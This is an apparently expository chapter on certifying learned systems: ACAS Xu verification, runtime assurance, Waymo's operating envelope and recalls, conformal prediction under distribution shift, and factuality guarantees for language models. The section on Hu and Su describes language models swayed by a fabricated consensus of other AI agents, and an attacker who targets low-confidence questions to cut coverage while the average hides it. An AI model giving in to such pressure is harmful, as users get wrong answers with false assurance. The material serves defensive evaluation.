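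In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks with a solver that searches for violations. Each of the 300 neurons in a network outputs max(0, x), which is either zero or its input unchanged. For any fixed choice of which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input in a region breaks the property. There are 2³⁰⁰ such choices, too many to check one by one, so the solver rules out large groups of them together. If the solver finishes without finding a violation, the property holds throughout the region.

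Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft flying fast. This region is only about one part in 40 million of the input space, but it contains a practically unlimited number of inputs. The proof covers all of them without assuming that similar inputs produce similar outputs, so it rules out even scattered errors that testing could miss. For a different property, the solver found an input for which a network gave advice that the property forbids.

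These proofs cover the advice a network gives at one moment. They don't show that the sensors measure distance correctly or that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters, in which each piece of advice changes the situation the next one must address. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters that end in a collision. Katz and colleagues' proofs remain correct, but the properties they proved are not enough to make the aircraft safe.

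Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine the networks with parts of the original table. The system uses a network only in regions of the input space where verification shows that its advice is acceptable compared with the table's, and uses the table everywhere else. This operating envelope can exclude the networks' errors wherever they occur, however irregular its shape, because a computer can check the five input numbers against a list of regions. The method works because the table already defines the right answer for every input. Nobody has a comparable table for photographs of runways, or even a formula for which arrays of pixels show a runway.

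### Letting a simpler controller take over

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe without requiring proof that its learned part is accurate. Lui Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes an early form called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, fully verifiable controller as backup. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could not keep it safe. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

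Suppose a learned controller taxis an aircraft towards a line that it must not cross. The brakes can reliably slow the aircraft by a metres per second every second, and the engines can speed it up by at most b. The decision module checks the speed v and the distance d to the line every Δ seconds. It may leave the learned controller in charge until the next check only if

d > vΔ + ½bΔ² + (v + bΔ)² / 2a

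The first two terms are the farthest the aircraft can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 1 and a check every half second, the brakes have to take over about 33 metres from the line. If the learned controller gave bad commands half the time, the aircraft would brake more often but still not cross the line.

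This is aviation's best method for handling scattered errors. The decision module checks only whether the machine can still recover from the worst command the learned part could give, so it does not have to predict which inputs the learned part will get wrong. The safety argument then depends on the decision module, the brakes and the measurements of speed and distance.

Those measurements are also the main limitation. The rule works if a reliable instrument measures the distance to the line, but not if the learned part has to find the line. If a camera network misses the line, the formula receives a distance that is too large, and the brakes come on too late. Runtime assurance therefore suits learned controllers better than learned perception, unless a second sensor can independently measure the same thing. Runtime assurance also needs a safe state within reach. A taxiing aircraft can stop,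 but a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

### Hazards nobody has listed

Driverless cars depend heavily on learned perception and share the road with people who do unexpected things. The international standard ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, as when a camera works as designed but the software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can remove a known hazard by changing the design or restricting the ODD. They have to search for unknown hazards through driving, simulation and analysis until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

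In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for roughly estimating the chance that the next observation is of a new kind. If a test fleet has recorded 200 hazardous surprises, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next is of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%, assuming that driving conditions stay the same and the surprises are independent. This figure soon falls if a system's failures come from a few common causes, but if they are scattered, nearly every failure is the first of its kind and the figure stays high however many the developer fixes.

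UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The argument must address a list of subjects, including the limits of the ODD and what the vehicle does when it leaves that domain, but the standard does not set a maximum crash rate. Developers must also track measurements that would show if one of their assumptions is false. For example, if the argument assumes that the car recognises road works, every closed lane it enters is evidence against the safety case, even if nobody gets hurt.

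### Waymo's envelope in use

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the longest public record of an envelope in use. The operational design domain in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) covers freeways, city streets and rural roads within a mapped area, at all speed limits, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, its design should allow it to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over.

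By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. In its online safety data, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

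The average again combines parts of the envelope with very different results. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. The cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with about 169 expected. (These counts include crashes caused by the other driver.) Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. The human figures also leave out freeways, because the cars have driven too few miles there for a comparison. Freeways were part of the approved ODD, but the published data were not enough to show how safe the cars were on them.

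Waymo's operating envelope failed on freeways. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. In Phoenix they drove past ramp closure signs, and near San Francisco they drove between cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given more weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, changed the software and began to resume the trips on 25 June.

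The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then withdrew them from freeways in every other market, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

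The 13 entries in the spring happened on three days, seven of them on 18 May alone, which makes it hard to accept Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Every car runs much the same software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Seven cars failing at the same road works are therefore statistically closer to one failed trial than to seven. Such failures also reflect a fixed gap in what the software can handle more than bad luck, and a large fleet will keep repeating them until someone closes the road or changes the software.

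None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't affect the crash rate. A driver who strays into closed lanes without hitting anyone also has a perfect crash record, but could hit workers there another night. A good crash rate is therefore compatible with the incursions, and the DMV was right not to judge the incursions by it.

### Conditions and errors

An ODD limits the conditions in which a car drives, but the car can still make errors within those conditions. The freeway closures were inside Waymo's ODD, and so were several other situations that people find easy. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before its warning signals were off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water.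 This defect led to a recall after an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of road in April 2026.

| Situation | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with its stop signals on | Drove on too early | New software |
| Flooded road | Slowed, then could enter the water | Tighter weather limits |
| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | Entered closed lanes or ramps | Freeway limits, then new software |
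| Freeway closures, autumn 2026 | Entered closed lanes again | No driverless freeway trips |
| Police hand signals | Did not stay stopped | New software |

In each case, the company or the regulator found the error in use and then changed either the software or the envelope. Changing the envelope works only if the errors share a condition that the system can recognise. A car can recognise a freeway from a map. Excluding only freeways with a closed lane would rule out far fewer trips, but the car would have to recognise the closed lane, which it had failed to do. Information from outside the car can narrow the exclusion. In the spring, Waymo improved how it identified construction that road authorities had planned in advance, but this cannot help with unannounced closures.

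The recalls also show why this approach suits cars better than a system whose errors are scattered. People could easily have avoided Waymo's known failures, but those failures involved identifiable conditions, such as school buses, floods and closed lanes, and engineers could act on each one. If the same number of failures had nothing in common, engineers would have no condition to remove from the ODD.

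Potter reports that before the freeways reopen, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If "reliably" meant entering fewer than one in 1,000 closures, the cars would have to handle about 3,000 different closures without a failure to demonstrate it with 95% confidence.

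## What happens to the guarantee when inputs or models change?

A test in which driverless cars handled 3,000 road closures without a failure would support a claim about future closures only if they resembled the tested ones and the software stayed the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to establish a guarantee and the cases a system encounters in use.

Suppose a bank's assistant answers customers' questions whenever its confidence is above a threshold. The bank checks 10,000 of these answers and finds 170 errors:

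| Kind of question | Answers checked | Errors | Error rate | Share of answers a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 60% |
| Disputed payment | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 40% |

The overall error rate is 1.7%, and the bank can certify at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. Then a wave of card fraud raises disputes from 10% to 40% of the answers. The overall rate rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8%, or 3.8%, even though the model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of question have not changed. The overall rate exceeds 2% once disputes make up more than a seventh of the answers.

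This change would not matter if the errors were spread evenly over both kinds of question. Even then, a change in a less visible feature, such as how customers phrase their questions, could matter.

### Weighting the old cases

Tibshirani and colleagues described a repair for prediction sets in 2019, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It gives each calibration case x a weight called the likelihood ratio:

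w(x) = (how common x is in use) / (how common x is in the calibration set)

In the bank's case, a dispute gets a weight of 40/10, or 4, and a routine question gets 60/90, or 2/3. The weighted error count is 90 × 2/3 + 80 × 4 = 380, and the weights of all the cases add up to 10,000, so the correct error rate is 3.8%. The bank can then look for a stricter threshold at which the weighted rate is below 2%.

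For prediction sets, the threshold becomes the smallest score such that calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least 95% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite because its true value is unknown. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test cases. When the researchers resampled the test cases to favour certain conditions, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%.

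Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few cases count for a lot. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the bank, this is 10,000² / 20,000, so its 10,000 cases are worth about 5,000. Bounds that scale with the largest weight can be much looser. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a weight of about 21 on one group and 0.99 on everything else. Such a bound is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the group makes up only about 1% of the cases in use.

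The bank can estimate the weights from new questions without knowing the right answers, so this repair takes little work. But it works only if the right answer to each question and the model's response to it stay the same. If the bank changes its refund rules, some answers that were right become wrong, and the bank cannot detect this by reweighting old cases. Weighting also cannot help with kinds of questions missing from the calibration set.

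### The price of estimating the weights

A firm may want a guaranteed minimum answer rate as well as a low error rate. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that either certifies both or issues no certificate. The procedure uses labelled cases from the old setting to bound the error rate and unlabelled cases from the new one to bound the answer rate.

Across 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 when the weights were known but in only 8 when they were estimated. None of these certificates was wrong. Methods without a guarantee for both quantities did much worse. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction issued certificates in 40 settings, and in all 40 they were wrong far more often than allowed.

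In one setting, the version with known weights needed about 16,000 cases to issue a certificate every time, while the version with estimated weights needed about a million. Part of that difference comes from other details of the two procedures. The method divides inputs into groups and estimates one weight for each, so using more groups describes the change more finely but requires more cases. With about a million cases, it issued a certificate every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16.

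Using few groups is risky when errors are scattered, because the method assumes that the mix within each group stays the same. Liu and colleagues also simulated a shift within each group towards error-prone inputs. The estimated weights could not reflect this change, and some certificates were then wrong. A bank that sorts questions into "routine" and "dispute" has the same weakness if errors depend on the customer's wording. More groups might capture the wording, but would soon require an impractical number of cases. Knowing only an upper limit on the weights would not be enough either, because Liu and colleagues prove that no procedure can then reliably certify both quantities, however much data it has.

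On real data, the procedure did not certify a system when its inputs changed from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. A later analysis suggested that no threshold could have met both targets there, so collecting more data would not have helped.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

A firm that learns the right answers as it goes can adjust the threshold without estimating any weights. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α in the conformal rule with a setting α_t that changes after every case:

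α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005, which makes them smaller. The setting stays level on average when one set in ten misses.

The method was tested on predicting how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed rule's coverage fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule's coverage, measured over two-year windows, stayed close to 90%.

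The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent chooses, but it covers only the long-run average. After T cases, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the initial setting. With the numbers above, and a start at 10%, this is 181/T. After 1,000 cases the guarantee allows a gap of 18 percentage points, and narrowing the gap to 1 point takes 18,100 cases. In the worst case, a long run of very easy cases could raise the setting so far that more than 200 misses in a row would follow before the sets became large enough. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the sets fluctuate more. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also gives bounds on short-term coverage, but these need smoothness assumptions about the scores.

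Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on language models that had to keep the error rate among their answers below 10%. In 16 transfers, the threshold came from one dataset, such as quiz questions, and the test cases from another, such as real search queries. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and so did the adaptive one at each of seven step sizes. The few runs that met the target declined nearly every input. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new inputs, so by the abstention floor they had to decline at least a third of those inputs to meet the target.

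Adaptive thresholds appeared to work better when the inputs changed gradually. In a test with data ordered by date or source, they cut violations across 25 configurations from 15 to 1.

Two features of Kotte's rule give reason to doubt both results as evidence about adaptive thresholds. The rule counts a declined question as a success, so a system that answers a fifth of its questions and gets half of those wrong appears to have a 10% error rate. As printed, the rule also lowers the confidence threshold after errors, which makes the system answer more questions. That may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed rule, a correct version could have performed quite differently.

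The paper's theoretical result does not depend on that rule. If a system gets feedback only on the questions it answers, and the inputs can change in any way, no procedure can guarantee the system's error rate unless the system never answers. While the system declines, it gathers no evidence about whether answering has become safe, and conditions can worsen just as it starts answering again. A monitor that also received the correct answers to declined questions had no violations on the same 16 transfers. It declined whenever it could not certify the error rate, and on other data, where the target was achievable, it answered 65% to 97% of inputs.

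In practice, the bank would often find it harder to check the questions the assistant answers than the ones it declines. Staff handle the declined questions, so they produce correct answers to compare with what the assistant would have said. Nobody routinely checks the assistant's own answers, so the bank would need to grade a random sample of them for as long as the system runs.

### A separate threshold for each known regime

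A firm that expects a few distinct regimes, such as ordinary weeks and fraud waves, can treat them like groups fixed in advance and certify a threshold for each. It then has to tell which regime it is in.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, built a system of this kind for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a support ticket. It measures how far each input lies from examples of the known regimes and uses the threshold of the nearest one. If none is close, it uses a more cautious threshold. They certified the thresholds with Learn then Test, aiming for at most 10% errors among the answers, and then tested two small models in nine changed environments. Some environments had new subjects, some a different mix of right answers, and others altered lists of options. Three training runs for each model gave 27 tests:

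| Rule for deciding when to answer | Violations, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Violations, 4-billion-parameter model | Share of inputs answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score, one threshold | 5 | 3 | 38% and 56% |
| Highest option probability, one threshold | 15 | 5 | 43% and 56% |
| Conformal set with a single option | 14 | 9 | 54% and 74% |
| Full system with regimes | 4 | 6 | 33% and 60% |

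The learned score combines the model's highest probability with other signs of uncertainty, such as the gap between its top two options and the number of options. The conformal sets did badly partly because their guarantee does not apply separately to single-option sets. Choosing a threshold for each regime made little difference. The tests share many of the same questions, so gaps of one or two violations mean little.

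Using the stricter of two certified thresholds for every input gave the fewest violations, 3 and 2, but Saeed and colleagues found that rule only after seeing the results. At a 5% target, the full system had no violations, but it declined every changed input on the smaller model and nearly 99% on the larger one.

On some new subjects, no threshold would have helped much. When the smaller model sorted banking questions into 77 categories or financial news into 20, even its most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. A better score may help in less extreme cases. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built scores from the internal layers of language models and got a better trade-off between errors and set size when the subject changed, but they do not claim that this restores the guarantee.

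Detecting a change also does not show that the change matters. In SHIFT-JEV, a monitor that counted how often the model chose each option caught at least 95% of the changes in the mix of right answers, but those changes had not reduced accuracy. Saeed and colleagues accept that no guarantee is possible for changes that nobody has seen before. When a new regime appears, the system can certify a threshold for it only after someone has labelled a fresh batch of cases.

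### The same question, answered differently

A model's behaviour can change even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then added a made-up conversation to the same questions, in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other agents disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer, coverage rose slightly.

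Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system and simulated an attacker who did not know the right answers but targeted the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so someone watching the average might not notice the larger drop.

Weighting cannot repair this, because the questions are equally common before and after, so every weight is 1. Counting the conversation as part of the input could change the weights, but the attacker chooses the conversation and can change it after the defender has estimated them. Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage by enlarging the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then gave a single answer on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone.

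The models differed widely in how easily their answers could be swayed. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-2-9B kept its 90% coverage, while Qwen2.5-7B's coverage fell to 61%. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. But many assistants now read web pages, earlier messages or the output of other agents before they answer, and any of these can change the answer to a question in the calibration set.

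Routine changes to how a model runs can weaken the guarantee as much as an attack can. Operators often store a model's numbers with less precision to save memory (quantization) or change its temperature, which controls how strongly it favours its top choices. Suppose that a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 80%, and that the prediction set includes every answer with at least 7%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The right answer then drops to 5.9% and out of the set, even though the order of the answers is the same, because the threshold was set for the old probabilities.

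Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models under 12 combinations of precision and temperature. On a hard set of exam questions, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used in calibration. When they differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% with the worst mismatch. Coverage fell much less on some other tasks. One repair is to calibrate under every setting the operator might use and keep the most conservative threshold. This maintains coverage under all of those settings but makes the prediction sets larger.

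A new version of the model is a bigger change, since its errors may fall on different questions. EASA avoids the problem by covering only frozen models, but a firm that rents a language model may have no such control. It can at least compare the two versions on the same questions. Every error of the new version is either on a question that the old version also got wrong, or on one where the two answers differ. If both versions answer the same questions, then

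new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

If the certified error rate was 2% and the old and new versions disagree on 0.5% of questions, the new error rate is at most 2.5%, apart from the uncertainty in measuring the disagreement. The firm can compare the versions without knowing the right answers, and it can tighten the bound by checking only the questions on which they differ. If they disagree on 10% of questions, it has to check many more.

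### When users respond to the envelope

Publishing an envelope can change the inputs. Suppose a law firm announces that its assistant is certified for contracts of up to ten pages. Someone with a forty-page contract may split it into four parts. Each part passes the membership test, but its clauses may depend on definitions in another part, and the calibration set contained no such fragments. People may also start submitting difficult work that they would previously have done themselves.

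Harder inputs raise the graded system's error rate, while the even system's stays at 2% regardless of difficulty. With the hardest tenth of inputs excluded, the graded system errs on 0.22% of the inputs it accepts, but it errs on 18% of the excluded ones. If hard inputs get past the test and come to make up one in twenty of those accepted, its error rate on accepted inputs rises to about 1.1%.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, examine how strong such a response can be before guarantees become impossible. They describe its strength by a number L, which limits how far the distribution of cases can move for a given change in the system. They want prediction sets that are valid once the system and its users have settled down, so that retraining the system would no longer change it. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee this in every possible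 case without sometimes returning sets that contain all the answers. If L is below 1, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (1 − L)²

compared with a population that does not react. This is 4 times as many at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9.

In their lending example, a bank gives loans to applicants above a certain credit score, and getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying. L is the size of that effect multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any score. If the effect is 20 percentage points and the maximum density is 2, with scores running from 0 to 1, L is 0.4 and the bank needs about 2.8 times as much data. For a general-purpose language model, L would have to describe how millions of people change what they ask, which is much harder to estimate.

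A firm can limit the risk by widening the envelope in steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a threshold so strict that it causes no errors, collect cases from the people who use the system under it, and then loosen it a little. A new threshold is acceptable if

observed error rate + statistical margin + τ × (size of the step) ≤ target

The error rate is a share of all inputs, including declined ones, and τ allows for the users' reaction. Suppose the target is 2%, the current cases would give 1% errors under the new threshold, the margin is 0.4% and τ is 0.1. The step can be at most 0.06. The firm repeats this until further steps would gain too little. Every threshold it uses meets the target with high probability, but only if τ is larger than the users' true sensitivity, which the firm has to judge from experience. The firm also needs the right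 answers for cases that the current threshold declines, since the next threshold may accept them.

Some users will deliberately look for inputs that the model gets wrong. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers people who learn how a model works and alter their inputs to their own advantage, as a loan applicant might. If a model always fails on the same one in 1,000 inputs, someone trying inputs at random will find a failure after about 1,000 attempts on average. If such people then send 1% of the traffic and submit only inputs they know will fail, the overall error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, even though the model and everyone else's requests have not changed. Regular checks on a random sample would eventually reveal the increase, but only after the system had given many of the wrong answers.

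## Can open-ended language-model use be certified?

Most of the guarantees so far have covered systems that pick from a list or give one short answer. People often ask language models for longer, open-ended text, such as a biography, a summary or advice. Some researchers have extended guarantees to this kind of text, and their methods work whether or not the model's errors follow a pattern.

A long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. A biography may contain ten statements, nine of them true. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) therefore delete the doubtful statements and certify the rest, a method they call conformal factuality.

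### Deleting claims until the rest is reliable

Suppose a firm wants at least 90% of its model's biographies to contain no false statement, and has 99 biographies for calibration.

1. A language model splits every biography into short claims that someone can check separately.
2. Each claim gets a score. A score that worked well comes from asking the model the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers support the claim.
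3. People mark every claim in the calibration biographies as right or wrong.
4. The firm finds each biography's safe threshold, the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are right. If the best-supported false claim appears in two of the five extra answers, the safe threshold is just above two.
5. The firm sorts the 99 safe thresholds and takes the 90th smallest. It deletes every claim in a new biography that scores below this value, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

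The proof applies the ranking argument behind ordinary conformal prediction to the safe thresholds. It assumes that the new biography is exchangeable with the other 99, but it holds for any model, any score and any arrangement of errors. The quality of the score affects only how much text is kept.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and checked every claim by hand:

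| Task | Answers with no wrong claim, before | Answers with no wrong claim, after | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions from a search engine | about 78% | about 93% | about three quarters |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about 90% |

Most of the biographies lost around half their claims, so the method was not just removing all the claims from the hard ones. In the biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, the method deleted a birth date and some award nominations but kept the newspaper that employed him and the subjects of his books.

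The targets are loose, and 50 labelled answers cannot support one stricter than about 2%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of error-free answers matched the target on average but varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Much of that variation is noise from testing on only 25 answers in each split, but a firm that calibrates once on 25 answers could still miss its target by a wide margin.

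### What later methods repair

Deleting claims helps little when the whole answer is wrong. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed giving the user several answers, with a guarantee that at least one is acceptable. Ordinary conformal prediction compares every possible answer with a threshold, but nobody can list every possible answer in free text. The paper's method instead samples answers from the model, discards any that score too low or nearly repeat an earlier one, and stops once a score for confidence that the set contains a good answer is high enough. Learn then Test, the procedure for certifying thresholds, sets the cut-offs for quality, similarity and stopping.

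Taking more samples from a language model does not help on prompts where it fails every time. If each sample instead had an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, five samples would include an acceptable answer 97% of the time. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much these repeated failures limit a coverage guarantee. If 200 of 2,000 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among 20 samples, no rule for choosing among the samples can get the miss rate much below 10%. In tests of five models on six datasets, coverage usually fell short when the target miss rate was below this minimum and held when it was above. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, but by less and less.

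Someone still has to choose from a valid set. A radiologist can pick the right report out of four, but a patient probably can't.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) address a weakness of conformal factuality, which is that its guarantee holds only on average. In their test on biographies, the original method's error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. They fit a threshold that depends on features of the prompt. This brought the error rate close to the target for both well-known and obscure people, but it deleted more claims from the biographies of obscure people.

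The method's other weakness is that it deletes too much. On medical questions with a 90% target, it kept 24% of the claims in GPT-3.5's answers. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by training a score that combines four existing ones. They also let the guaranteed probability vary from answer to answer. In their example, a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. When they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims, the guaranteed probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were accurate on average.

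A user could treat an answer as inside the operating envelope only when that probability is high. But if the probability never exceeds 85%, no answer has a guaranteed error rate below 15%.

Deleting a step from a chain of reasoning can leave a later step unsupported, even if the later step is true. For example, step 3 of a solution may use a slope defined in step 2. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a graph of which steps depend on which, and keep a step only if everything it depends on is also kept. On mathematics problems, they reached a 90% target while keeping close to 80% of the claims, but only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer.

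The shortened solutions were also a useful starting point. When the researchers gave them back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%, but only to 26% with solutions from the original method.

Together these methods provide good evidence that free text can come with a guarantee when the task is well defined and labelled examples are available. The models tested were weak by current standards. A model that makes fewer mistakes would need to delete less to reach the same target, although a hospital or a bank would probably want a stricter target.

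### Which prompts does the guarantee cover?

All of these guarantees assume that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model receives relevant documents along with the question. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and filtered the answers of a smaller model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

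They also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Putting enough false claims into the calibration set as well restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this limit, as do Cherian and colleagues. They reply that conformal methods already exist for changing conditions, and Cherian and colleagues' own method can protect against changes specified in advance. That answer is fair for a firm with one steady task, because the firm can recalibrate when something changes, but it is less convincing for a general assistant, whose users can start asking about something new on any day.

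The provider of a general assistant can treat last month's requests as a population and draw a random sample from them. A certificate based on that sample would cover only average performance across all requests, from pupils' homework to nurses' questions about doses. The nurses need a guarantee for questions like theirs, and guarantees for separate groups require a list of the groups and a fresh set of labelled cases for each.

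### Who decides what counts as correct?

An error rate also requires a rule for what counts as an error. Quach and colleagues call this rule an admission function and used a different one for each task. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly. A news summary had to share enough wording with one that a person had written. For chest X-rays, a second model extracted 14 findings from the generated report and from a radiologist's report, and all 14 had to match. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if a model rated it similar enough in meaning to the reference. All of these rules are stand-ins for correctness. For example, "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

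Human judgement is also a difficult standard to apply. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by paid crowd-workers. They counted subjective claims as right and unverifiable ones as wrong, but another team might do the opposite. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on what the annotator considers true. Two sensible people may disagree about whether advice on wording a difficult letter is good at all.

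Because human labels are expensive, many researchers use a language model to judge the answers. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check its own medical claims against reference answers, some of which were also written by a language model. The certificate then limits how often the judge would reject an answer. The true error rate can exceed the certified one by as much as the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, as with a faulty answer key.

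Some proponents reply that bad labels make a certificate more cautious rather than false. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of photographs, tested this by flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random. The share of inputs on which the system abstained rose from 25% to 77%, and the true error rate fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that judge which of two responses is better. The error rate stayed below the 10% target even with 20% of the labels flipped, though in many of those tests the system answered almost nothing.

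The reply works if the judge's mistakes are random, but not if they are lenient. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Flipping 5% of the labels at random turns about 48 right answers into apparent errors and hides only two or three real ones, so the measured error rate is about 9.5% instead of 5%. With a judge that never rejects a right answer but misses half of the wrong ones, the measured rate would be 2.5%. Model judges are likely to make lenient mistakes because different models tend to fail on the same prompts, as Kelly and colleagues found with elementary questions.

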